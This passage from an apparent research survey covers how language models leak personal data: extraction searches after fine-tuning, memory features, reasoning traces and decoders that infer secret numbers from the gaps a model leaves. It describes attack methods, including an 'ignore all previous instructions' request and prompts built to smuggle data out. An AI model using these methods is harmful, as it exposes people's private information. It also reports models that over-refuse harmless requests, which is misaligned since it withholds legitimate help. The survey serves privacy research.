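With 50 guesses, the original model, which had never seen the chats, scored half as high as the fine-tuned model on e-mail addresses and 70% as high on cities. The figure for cities would have been higher if the researchers had not excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the original model guessed for nearly everyone. The result was similar for e-mail addresses in the legal data, where fine-tuning raised Recall@50 from 6.12% to 14.88%.

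The attack still recovered almost no dates of birth, probably because a name gives almost no hint of the digits and each date occurred only a few times in training. Ten-digit policy numbers would be at least as hard to guess, so the attack would probably recover them no more often, but this has not been tested.

Subtracting the original model's score removes much of the guesswork, but perhaps not all. Fine-tuning also teaches the model which cities are common in the data and what the invented e-mail addresses look like, which could improve its guesses about people whose chats it never saw. Running the search on personas left out of training would measure this improvement, as Luo and colleagues did for pre-training data using unseen examples. Guessing is less likely to explain the e-mail results, because the program that generated the addresses usually added extra letters or digits to the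 name.

Recall@50 for medical e-mail addresses rose from 15.85% to about 21% when the prompt also gave the person's demographic details, a few keywords about symptoms, or the whole training record with the personal details removed. Recall also reached 21% when the prompt gave no further facts about the person and only imitated the style of the training data, with a generic complaint such as a headache. So the resemblance to the training text probably mattered more than the facts, as it did with the blank e-mail headers that Makhlouf and colleagues used. An attacker could easily learn that style by talking to the insurer's chatbot.

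How often a detail occurred in the training data had no consistent effect. But every detail occurred fewer than ten times, and in Makhlouf and colleagues' data, repetition also made little difference below about a dozen occurrences.

### Who could run such a search

Among three Qwen models, the larger ones leaked more after fine-tuning. When the prompt included a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning changed Recall@5 for e-mail addresses by −0.61 points at three billion weights, 4.78 at seven billion and 13.84 at fourteen billion. A DeepSeek model with seven billion weights showed only small gains, so size was not the only factor. Fine-tuning also increased leakage in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been through chat training. When only the person's name was known, its Recall@25 for e-mail addresses rose from 3.06% to 11.38%.

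The search's main practical limit is that it needs the model's token probabilities, and a customer using the insurer's chat window sees only text. Repeated sampling can work with text alone, so it gives a rough idea of what this customer could achieve. On the medical data, it reached a Recall@50 of 4.03% for e-mail addresses, about a quarter of COVA's score. The attacker must also know or assume that the person's chats were in the training data, because the model will produce 50 plausible guesses even for someone whose chats were not.

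Some companies give programmers access to their models' token probabilities. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public interface, which returned probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. They left out the correction for common answers because the interface could not score a chosen candidate after a different prompt. Even so, with only the name known, Recall@50 rose from 5.45% to 13.18% for e-mail addresses and from 2.91% to 8.09% for cities. The leak therefore also occurs in closed models, whose weights are not public.

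Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Janus Interface* that fine-tuning can also revive personal details that a model memorised in pre-training but no longer readily produces. Tampering with the training data or the model itself can increase leakage further. Furukawa and Oprea showed this for crowdsourced training examples, and *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) showed it for tampering with the model.

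### Real patient records

Data about invented personas can be published, but it doesn't show how much a model would reproduce from real records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, made up of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each one against the patient's own notes.

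These figures are not comparable with Recall@50, because Li and colleagues prompted the model with text from the records and counted the details it reproduced, instead of asking about a named person. Some of the 901 names may belong to staff, since the example they give is a doctor's signature. The model could also have guessed some of the ages, and they did not subtract the details it would have produced before fine-tuning.

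Developers often stop fine-tuning when the loss on held-out examples stops falling, partly to keep the model from memorizing its training data. Li and colleagues tested whether this works by saving a medical version of Llama after each pass through the data. The share of outputs that copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the training records had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. It reached 7.53% by the seventh, when held-out loss was lowest and diagnoses were most accurate. Stopping there would avoid a further rise to 11.61% by the tenth pass, but most of the copying developed while the model was still improving.

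### Masking the details first

The insurer could instead remove identifying details, such as the account number, from the chats before training on them. King and colleagues read the policies of six chatbot developers and found that some do not disclose whether they do this.

Furukawa and Oprea tested scrubbing with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that masks personal details by type. It found every e-mail address and almost every name, but correctly labelled only 53% of locations. It masked some others under a wrong label, such as a person's name, and left 38% of all locations in plain text. It also masked much that was not personal. Only 13% of what it marked as a date or time was one, and the rest included medication doses and postcodes. The reported scores for the medical and legal data are identical to two decimal places in all but one entry, which is surprising for such different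 texts, so the figures may contain a copying error.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on the scrubbed data. By general measures, its answers were only slightly worse. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. Two measures of how closely its replies resembled the reference replies also fell slightly.

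The damage was much greater on tasks that need personal details. The researchers counted a reply as usable if it contained no leftover placeholder. The model trained on unscrubbed chats passed every time, but the one trained on scrubbed chats passed on only 64.3% of medical turns and 84.8% of legal ones. These rates may be too high, since a letter with the wrong name would count as usable. The second model had learned from masked replies to put placeholders in letters, so it wrote them even when the user or a retrieved document had supplied the real details. If Ruth asked such a model to polish her appeal, it might replace her name with [PERSON]. Szep and colleagues saw the same effect in their hospital model, whose output of masked tokens rose from 1,788 to 4,507 after training on masked follow-up plans.

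Furukawa and Oprea report no recovery rates for the scrubbed models, so their test measures the drawbacks of scrubbing but not how much leakage it prevents. The benefit should be large for e-mail addresses, because Presidio removed them all and the model could only guess. It is probably smaller for cities, because many locations remained in the replies the model was trained to predict.

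## How a model reveals what it was told in the conversation or keeps in memory

The policy number that Ruth pasted into a chatbot this morning is in the model's context, so scrubbing the insurer's support chats would not protect it. Models rarely recall a detail that occurred only once in their pre-training data, but one occurrence in the context is enough, because the model uses the whole context to predict each token and can copy from it.

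Chat training encourages such copying because, when a good reply repeats something from the context, such as a customer's name, copying it lowers the loss. Memory features rely on the same copying. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces ChatGPT's memory as a list of plain statements placed before the conversation. Its heading includes an instruction that the statements "should be considered" in the model's response, but no guidance on which facts suit which reader.

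Suppose a chatbot has stored Ruth's diagnosis. If a colleague borrows her tablet and asks what illness she has, the model might answer. If Ruth asks for a note to the head teacher about a day off, the model might add that her lithium dose has changed. Even if the note leaves out her illness, it might differ slightly from what the model would have written without knowing about it, and someone familiar with how the model usually writes could tell. These failures need separate tests because a model that passes one can fail another.

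### Answering a direct request

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad set of safety tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes an early test of direct requests. It puts people's details into a conversation and then asks the model for them. GPT-4 generally protected the details better than GPT-3.5, but both revealed them when the prompt included examples of an assistant doing so. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applies the test to newer reasoning models. Its prompts give the names and details of five people and ask about one of them. Some versions also include three example exchanges in which an assistant either answers such questions or declines them.

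Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used the test to measure the effect of preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They generated 100 examples for each of 18 types of personal information, for a total of 1,800 prompts. In their sample prompt, the operator tells the model that phone numbers are private and that it should not reveal them. The user then lists four people's numbers and asks for one of them, and the model gives it.

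The researchers tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then one of two kinds of preference training, using about 100,000 ranked pairs of answers from a general dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Leakage increased by 12% on average, mostly during preference training. The researchers attribute this to the ranked answers, especially those ranked for helpfulness, which they say make a model more inclined to comply with the latest request but don't teach it why privacy matters. Some of the increase may also come from the models getting better at answering questions of any kind.

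All of these models are now outdated. The result shows what preference training did to small models when their training data didn't cover privacy, which is not how leading developers train today. The sample prompt is an odd example of a leak, because the person who receives the phone number typed it a few lines earlier. It tests whether a model keeps following a secrecy instruction when a user asks it not to. That matters more when the details come from someone else, for example if the insurer's assistant has several customers' records in its context.

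Current models usually keep a secret when clearly told to. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, then asked for it in five ways, from a plain question to an order to ignore all previous instructions. None of the 160 requests succeeded.

Without a clear instruction to protect personal information, how often a model discloses it depends on the type of detail. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tests models on images that contain personal details. GPT-5.2 disclosed every date of birth and 85.7% of phone numbers, but only 2.0% of credit card numbers. Claude 4 disclosed 89.0% of US social security numbers, because it tended to comply first and warn afterwards. Adding a protective instruction reduced GPT-5.2's overall disclosure rate from 38.2% to zero, but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash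 on the artificial images. One possible explanation in *VisualLeakBench* is that developers have trained models to refuse particular formats, such as card numbers, rather than to recognise private information in general. Whoever uploads an image can normally read it already, so these percentages are a better measure of how cautious the models are than of how much harm they cause.

### Adding details that do not belong

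The note to the head teacher is harder, because nobody asks for the diagnosis and the model has to include some personal details to write the note at all. *CIMemories* tests this situation, based on contextual integrity. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as money, health, housing and relationships. For each person, the model has about 46 writing tasks, each with a specific recipient and purpose, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. In the average task, about 7 of the facts are necessary, 84 are inappropriate, and the rest are debatable and don't count.

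GPT-5 sorted the facts into groups. It labelled every combination of fact and task ten times in each of three roles, from a person who distrusts organisations to one who shares freely, and the researchers kept only the unanimous labels. DeepSeek-R1 then checked each message for facts stated explicitly and in full. The test is lenient because it skips disputed cases and overlooks hints. However, GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, and being scored against its own labels may have helped it.

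The test produces two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes. The model attempts each task five times, and Violation@5 is the share of facts that it reveals at least once in a task where they are inappropriate.

| Model | Violation@5 (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
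| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of facts it inappropriately disclosed at least once across many tasks, not the share of messages that leaked something. On average, each fact is inappropriate in about 26 of a person's tasks, so with five attempts at each task, GPT-5 has about 130 chances to disclose it. If it did so with probability p each time, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 1 − (1 − p)¹³⁰, which reaches 25% when p is only about 0.2%. This estimate is rough because GPT-5 discloses some facts more often than others, but it shows how rare errors add up. With a single attempt at each task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. The cumulative figure is the relevant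 one for a long-term user, although no single recipient sees all of the disclosures.

Some of the errors were absurd, such as a message to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus and one to a personnel department that detailed the writer's divorce case. In others, the model chose the right subject but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones at least once.

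Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between withholding inappropriate facts and including necessary ones, since GPT-4o revealed the fewest inappropriate facts but also left out the most necessary ones. This holds only loosely across models, as GPT-5 did better than o3 on both scores and Mistral did badly on both. The trade-off is clearer within a single model. Instructions that stressed privacy made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones, as if it had simply become terser. In the Qwen3 family, larger models did better than small ones up to a point, after which size made little difference. Adding irrelevant facts to GPT-5's memory steadily increased its violations, while completeness stayed the same. So the risk grows as a chatbot stores more facts about a user over the years, even if the model itself doesn't change.

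*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring another benchmark to this dataset. Many of the stored facts make sense only next to others, and much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Further training can improve or worsen the scores. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses *CIMemories* to show that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can make it volunteer stored details, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model against improper disclosure lowered its Violation@5 after 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5%.

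### What commercial assistants keep and pass on

*CIMemories* used memories written by the researchers, but in *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what real products store. In June and July 2026 they set up free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika for two invented people. Each person had about 83 personal attributes, with unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The details came up in ordinary conversations, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything.

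The researchers then deleted the chat history but left the stored memories, and checked which attributes each assistant could still produce. ChatGPT kept 80.7% of them, including 91% of the health attributes. Claude kept 31.3%, but these included all the financial attributes. Assistants stored more when pasted text happened to contain phrases like "remember this". For Copilot, storage rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. If the letter Ruth pasted this morning began "Please remember your policy number", the chatbot might have treated that as an instruction to store it.

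Users could see only some of this, and Ruth can't remove an entry she doesn't know exists. Asking about individual attributes revealed on average 21 percentage points more of them than the memory pages listed, and the Gemini and Copilot pages listed none.

Deletion was also unreliable. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the history and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of the direct questions correctly, including some about a bowel disease, and Copilot answered 23.8%. Claude answered 0.6% and Gemini none, although Gemini revealed a few attributes when prompted less directly. The researchers could not see inside the products, so they could not tell whether the data was kept permanently or just deleted slowly.

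They also tested whether stored details could reach other people. Of the five, only Gemini would send an e-mail by itself in their tests. They counted a leak when the e-mail contained an attribute that was in memory but not in the current conversation, which happened 31.9% of the time. The e-mails disclosed details such as a miscarriage and a person's immigration status, but identifiers leaked at a rate of only 10%. GPT-5.2 was similarly cautious about card numbers in images. The prompts were adversarial, so the 31.9% shows that memories can leave an account but doesn't measure how often they do in normal use.

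### Private details in the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show the trace to the user, while others hide or summarise it. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, looked for personal details in the traces of open models. They combined 20 invented users, 26 details about each and 8 situations into 4,160 prompts. Each prompt contains the user's whole profile and asks for one detail, such as age, in a situation where sharing it may be right (a doctor's appointment) or wrong (a restaurant booking).

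Eight reasoning models were told to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values, but they almost entirely ignored this instruction. They used a placeholder in between 0.2% and 5.4% of reasoning traces, and a real detail in between 19% and 78%. The researchers examined 100 of the leaking traces by hand and found that in about three quarters, the model simply recalled the value. When asked about the user's age, the model began its trace by stating the age and only then considered whether to share it.

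A detail in a reasoning trace leaks only if someone reads the trace, which can happen by accident or through an attack. In 5.55% of outputs on average, the model kept reasoning in its answer, where the recipient would see it. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly declined to give the user's age to a restaurant, then started reasoning again and stated it. Green and colleagues also made models repeat their reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt. In 24.7% of cases, this exposed at least one detail that a similar attack on the prompt itself had not.

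Longer reasoning led models to reveal less private information in their answers but more in their reasoning traces. When the researchers increased the reasoning length from 175 to 1,050 tokens in three models, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 points on average, while the share of traces containing a private detail rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also withheld more of the details they should have shared.

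The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are safer than ordinary ones. In *CIMemories*, the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model committed fewer violations than the version without reasoning, with almost no loss of completeness. But Green and colleagues tested four reasoning models from the older Qwen2.5 32B family, and all four leaked more in their answers than the ordinary version, one of them by 27 points. The way a developer trains a model to reason probably affects leakage more than whether the model reasons at all.

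Removing private details from the reasoning trace helps only a little. When Green and colleagues replaced each one with a placeholder before the models answered, privacy improved by 3.1 points on average, but the models shared 8.1 points fewer of the details they were supposed to share. The gain may have been small because few leaks came from reasoning spilling into the answer. In a hand check of 100 leaking answers, this accounted for only 9.4% of leaks. The most common cause, at 39.8%, was that the model misjudged what the situation required. In another 10.9%, it assumed that anyone who asked was entitled to know.

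### What a reply gives away without stating it

The eight models that refused all 160 direct requests still leaked their secrets in other replies. Fairoze and colleagues put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits into each model's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and asked it for unrelated things. They then trained a decoder, a small language model that reads the replies and predicts the secret. An attacker can make training data for a decoder without access to anyone's real secret, because they can give the same commercial model invented secrets and record its replies.

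Decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% in full from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. The 82% required an adaptive method that used the digits guessed so far to choose the next request. Without it, the figure for Opus was 44%. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable for secrets of four or more digits.

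These are best cases, since the researchers report the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. The requests were harmless but not typical, and the most revealing ones asked for lists or tables of random numbers with as many digits as the secret. Recipes, quizzes and creative writing revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. But in a separate test with a one-digit secret, the researchers used 178 real requests from WildChat and removed every digit from the replies. A decoder still identified the secret from Opus's replies in 61.3% of 80 test cases, against 10% by chance, so the choice of words must also have varied with the secret.

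Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to "suppression", in which the model avoids the value it has to protect. Suppose the insurer's assistant has to protect a two-digit code, 47, and someone asks it for 1,000 random two-digit numbers. If it chose evenly from the 100 possibilities, each would appear about ten times. If it avoids 47 altogether, the missing number can reveal the code. A list of only 100 numbers would reveal little, because about 37 values would be missing by chance. In a list of 1,000, the probability that a particular value is missing by chance is about 1 in 23,000.

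For a secret with N digits, the researchers define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is the share of the N-digit numbers in the replies that match the secret. If 47 never appears, suppression is 1. If it appears 4 times in 1,000, suppression is 1 − 0.004/0.01 = 0.6, and if it appears as often as chance predicts, suppression is 0. Real models favour some numbers even without a secret, so the decoder has to learn a model's normal habits before it can recognise a gap. With four digits there are 10,000 possible values, and almost all of them are missing from any list of a few hundred. The model's avoidance probably extends to similar numbers, such as those with the same first digit. In longer secrets, the first digit was indeed the easiest to recover.

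Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the context also contained other numbers of the same length that the model did not have to protect. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from the models that leaked, but not from the others. The second test compared the eight models, and those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more. This correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly do. Among the models that leak, the pattern is less consistent. Opus suppressed its secrets less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

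Suppression would also explain why stronger secrecy instructions can backfire. The researchers trained a decoder on replies written under a standard instruction and then applied it to replies written under other wordings. For two-digit secrets, it recovered the following share of digits, where chance is 10%:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence | Note in a memory file |
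|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

The long policy forbids the model to output, paraphrase, encode or confirm the value. It seems to make Opus and GPT-5.4 avoid the value more consistently, which leaves a clearer gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the value almost completely under every wording, so emphasis made no difference. The decoder's lack of practice with the short sentence may partly explain the low figures for that wording, but it can't explain why the decoder did better under the long policy than under the instruction it had trained on. Each figure rests on only ten different secrets, so small differences between figures mean little.

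The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The instructions must also name the protected value, since a general request to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. The researchers estimate that training the adaptive decoder for four-digit secrets takes 200,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 for Opus. The attacker sends these queries to the public model, not to the assistant that holds the secret, and can use the same decoder against every user of that model. The attacker then needs replies from the assistant itself. For eight-digit secrets, the length of Ruth's account number, the best decoder got 41% of individual digits right, which is much better than chance but far from recovering the whole number. Using prompts designed to smuggle information out, the researchers also recovered complete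 Social Security numbers from assistants built on two of the models.

Ruth's diagnosis is not a number, and no instruction may have told the model to hide it. To test for leaks of this kind, Fairoze and colleagues took 15 memories of one invented person from *CIMemories*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of them each time and had it write messages for the benchmark's tasks. A trained classifier then read each message and guessed whether a particular memory had been in the context. They measured its success by its advantage:

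advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is how often the classifier predicts "present" when the memory was there, and the false-positive rate is how often it does so when the memory was not. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect guessing 1. The classifier's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that checked only for memories stated in the text. In one case, the classifier detected that the context contained a memory about two books on adoption, although the message explained changes in productivity at work and mentioned neither book.

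An advantage of 0.319 is still far from reliable. The classifier detected 63.8% of the memories that were present, but also falsely reported 31.9% of those that were absent. When the researchers lowered its false alarm rate to 2.4% to match the text-reading judge, it detected 14.0% of the memories, compared with the judge's 8.2%. Because it was trained and tested on one person's memories, it may have learned how those particular facts change a message, rather than how a diagnosis would affect anyone's messages. The head teacher would have to already suspect that Ruth had bipolar disorder and train a classifier for it before using the method against her, and any single note would then provide only weak evidence.

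## How leakage is measured, and what the scores miss

The leakage figures given so far measure different things. Recall@50 counts cases where the correct answer is among 50 guesses, Violation@5 counts facts that a model reveals at least once over many tasks, and the 16.9% from the attack on ChatGPT is a share of outputs. None of these figures gives the probability that a chatbot will reveal Ruth's diagnosis to someone on a given day.

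Anyone who measures leakage has to decide what counts as a leak, who is asking, how to confirm a leak and what to compare the result with, and each decision can change the result a lot. If only explicit statements of a fact count, the measure misses hints, including those a trained decoder can pick up. An attacker who sees token probabilities recovers more than a customer who sees only text. GPT-J produced more than ten times as many address-like strings as Makhlouf and colleagues could match to real Enron addresses, so without that check they would have reported far more leaks. Before it was given any of the private chats, the Qwen model that Furukawa and Oprea attacked already scored half as high on e-mail addresses as it did afterwards.

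### A perfect score for refusing everything

Many privacy tests prompt a model for personal details and report its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines. This rate is easy to compute, but a model that declines every request gets a perfect score.

Suppose Ruth's insurer tests three models on 1,000 requests. Of these, 500 are improper, such as a caller asking what illness his neighbour claimed for. The other 500 come from customers asking for information they are entitled to, such as their own policy number.

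| Model | Improper requests refused | Legitimate requests answered | Refusal rate on improper requests | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 500 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0 | 500 | 0% | 50% |
| Judges each request | 450 | 475 | 90% | 92.5% |

A test with only improper requests would rank the first model highest, even though it would never give Ruth her policy number. The last column corrects this, but it depends on the even split between the two kinds of request. If only one request in 1,000 were improper, the third model would be right about 95% of the time, and that figure would barely reflect the tenth of improper requests the model grants. The insurer therefore needs both rates, and has to decide how many annoyed customers it would accept to prevent one disclosed illness.

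The privacy awareness test from TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, has only the first half. Its 560 queries ask for seven types of personal information: bank accounts, driver's licences, home addresses, phone numbers, phone passwords, US social security numbers and the private keys used to log in to computers. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) included the test in *aiXamine*, a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests. They ran it once without further instructions and once after telling the model to follow a strict privacy policy. According to documentation from QCRI, the Qatari institute behind the platform, the score is the percentage of safe responses, meaning refusals.

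Two other tests on the platform help interpret the scores. In ConfAIde, a model rates how well 196 situations meet people's privacy expectations, and the platform calculates the correlation r between the model's ratings and people's. The score is 50 × (r + 1), so a model whose ratings are uncorrelated with people's gets 50. OR-Bench measures over-refusal with 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful.

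| Model | Refused, no policy | Refused, with policy | ConfAIde score | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 100% | 82.7 | 92.6% |
| Grok 3 | 95.7% | 100% | 85.6 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 59.6% | 100% | 87.4 | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 100% | 83.5 | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 91.4% | 81.5 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 52.2 | 57.0% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, is the only one with a perfect score in both conditions. But its ConfAIde score corresponds to a correlation of only 0.04 with people's ratings, so its refusals don't appear to depend on which disclosures people would mind. It also declined over 40% of the harmless prompts. Its combined privacy score in aiXamine is still slightly higher than that of DeepSeek Chat, whose ratings came closest to people's.

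OR-Bench can't replace the missing 500 legitimate requests, because privacy is only one of its ten categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused more than a third of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but granted most of the requests for personal information, so a model that refuses too much in general can still be too lax about privacy.

These models date from early 2025 or before and have since been replaced. Most of them already scored 100% with a privacy policy in place, so the test can do little to distinguish better models. Another aiXamine test, which asks for the email addresses of Enron employees, has the same problem. Every model got a perfect score when the prompt contained no examples. With five real names and addresses in the prompt, Gemini's score fell to 75.5%. But the examples also show the company's address format, so Gemini probably guessed some of the addresses it gave.

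### What models say about norms and what they do

A model that can tell a proper disclosure from an improper one may still make the improper one while carrying out a task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *PrivacyLens* to compare a model's judgments with its actions. They collected 493 "seeds", each of which briefly describes an improper flow of information using the five elements of contextual integrity. The seeds came from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid volunteers, and they kept those that at least two of three annotators judged privacy-sensitive.

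In one seed, an assistant e-mails John's manager that John is talking to other companies about a new job. GPT-4 expanded each seed into a vignette, a short story with names and circumstances, and software checks removed words such as "confidential" that would give the answer away. The researchers then turned the vignette into an agent trajectory, a record of an assistant using tools to carry out a request. John might ask for help with an e-mail to his manager, and the assistant finds a lunch with a recruiter in his calendar. GPT-4 simulated the tools, so no real person's data was involved. The record stops just before the e-mail, which the model being tested has to write.

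The researchers also asked each model directly whether such a disclosure would be acceptable. For the e-mails and other final messages, they calculated a leakage rate:

leakage rate = messages that reveal at least one sensitive item / 493

A small language model labeled each item by whether a reader could infer it from the message. Its labels matched the majority of four human judges in 92% of 153 checks, so a difference of a few points between two models' scores may come from labeling errors.

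Given the trajectories, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly, but it leaked in 26.4% of its own messages. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 99.8% and 38.3%. An instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leakage rate by only about two percentage points. The instruction made the stronger models mention privacy more often in their reasoning, but they sometimes leaked anyway.

Refusal distorts this test too, since an assistant that writes a useless e-mail leaks nothing. So the researchers had the small model rate how helpful each message was, and calculated a second leakage rate for only the helpful ones. The two rates differed most for Zephyr, a weak open model. With the privacy instruction, Zephyr had the lowest overall leakage rate of the nine models, at 19.3%, but the rate among its helpful messages was 34.9%.

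Every seed describes an improper flow, so the correct answer to the questions about norms is always "no", and a model that objects to all sharing would score 100%. The second rate doesn't fix this flaw. GPT-4's 97.6% therefore doesn't show that it can recognise a proper disclosure. The gap between what models answer and what they do may arise partly because they tend to be cautious when answering questions and helpful when writing e-mails. Either way, a user who tested an assistant by asking it about privacy would trust it too much.

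The leakage rates also measure bad cases rather than ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the user's request vague and planted the sensitive detail where the assistant would find it. All the models they tested are now outdated, but later results from *CIMemories* show that newer models still add details that don't belong.

### How many queries an extraction would take

Both of these tests measure how a model responds to a request. To measure what someone could extract from a model's training data, researchers often give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether its most likely continuation matches the rest. This method misses a text that the model produces only once in twenty attempts. Most developers also offer their models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, and some APIs let customers change how the model picks its words.

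*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) measures the risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. It defines a model behind an API as (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make the model produce any protected sequence of l tokens. A b of 10 means about a thousand queries, and a b of 20 means about a million.

Their estimate uses ranks. At each position, the model orders all possible tokens by probability, and the correct one has rank 1 if the model considers it the most likely. Suppose the correct token has rank 3. An attacker can restrict the model to its three most likely tokens, then raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, until each is about equally likely. The correct token then appears about a third of the time. For a whole sequence with ranks r₁ to r_l, the chance of success in one attempt is at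 most

p = 1 / (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_l)

and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The value of b is −log₂ p for the protected sequence that is easiest to extract.

Suppose the insurer's model splits Ruth's account number into eight tokens, one per digit, and the correct digits have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 2. The product of the ranks is 12, so p is 1/12 and b is about 3.6. An attacker who made twelve attempts would have up to a 65% chance of seeing the number. Guessing the eight digits at random would take 100 million attempts on average, which corresponds to a b of 26.6. A test based only on the model's most likely continuation would classify the number as safe, because three of the digits don't have rank 1.

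The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker has all the text before the protected sequence and knows the best settings for each token, which would require knowing the answer. It also uses the model's actual probability, instead of the formula, when a correct token falls outside the top tokens that the API reveals.

A test of the new estimate used Llama 3.1 8B and 900,000 overlapping 50-token sequences of web text. An older method, which always samples from the 40 most likely tokens, found only about 1.5% of the sequences extractable, even with 100,000 attempts. It could never find more because it cannot produce a sequence with even one token outside the top 40, a limit the new estimate doesn't have.

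Under this definition, b is zero for a whole dataset if the model reproduces even one protected sequence with certainty, however safe the rest are. Liu and colleagues therefore report the share of sequences in their experiments that an attacker could extract with a given amount of effort. The guarantee also weakens as the number of protected sequences grows. If extracting any particular account number takes a million queries, but the model has trained on a million account numbers, the definition no longer rules out one of them appearing on the first try.

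Many audits instead use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference doesn't guarantee resistance to extraction, or vice versa. Membership tests often look at how much training raised a text's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. If training raises the probability of Ruth's account number from one in a trillion to one in a billion, an attacker might detect that it was in the training data but could hardly extract it. An address like ruth.pellow@gmail.com could be likely before training and barely more likely afterwards, so a membership test would miss it even though it would be easy to extract. Differential privacy has the same limitation because it only bounds how much one record can change a model.

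For the same reason, a low b doesn't prove memorisation. Liu and colleagues found some sequences that were easy to extract even though the model had not trained on them. Their measure is useful for testing whether a detail can come out, whatever its origin. Calculating it requires the rank of each correct token, which a developer can look up but an outsider often can't. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5's API as providing no token probabilities.

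### Invented users with known profiles

Researchers can check a model's guesses about a person only if they know the truth, and for real conversations they seldom do. If a model guesses from a chat that the writer is a divorced nurse, nobody can confirm it without asking her. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating users from 240 profiles in a US health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation, medication and severity of depression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4, which acted as a supportive chatbot. Claude had instructions, reviewed by a psychotherapist, to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 then read the conversation without the profile and gave up to three guesses for each attribute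 it found evidence for.

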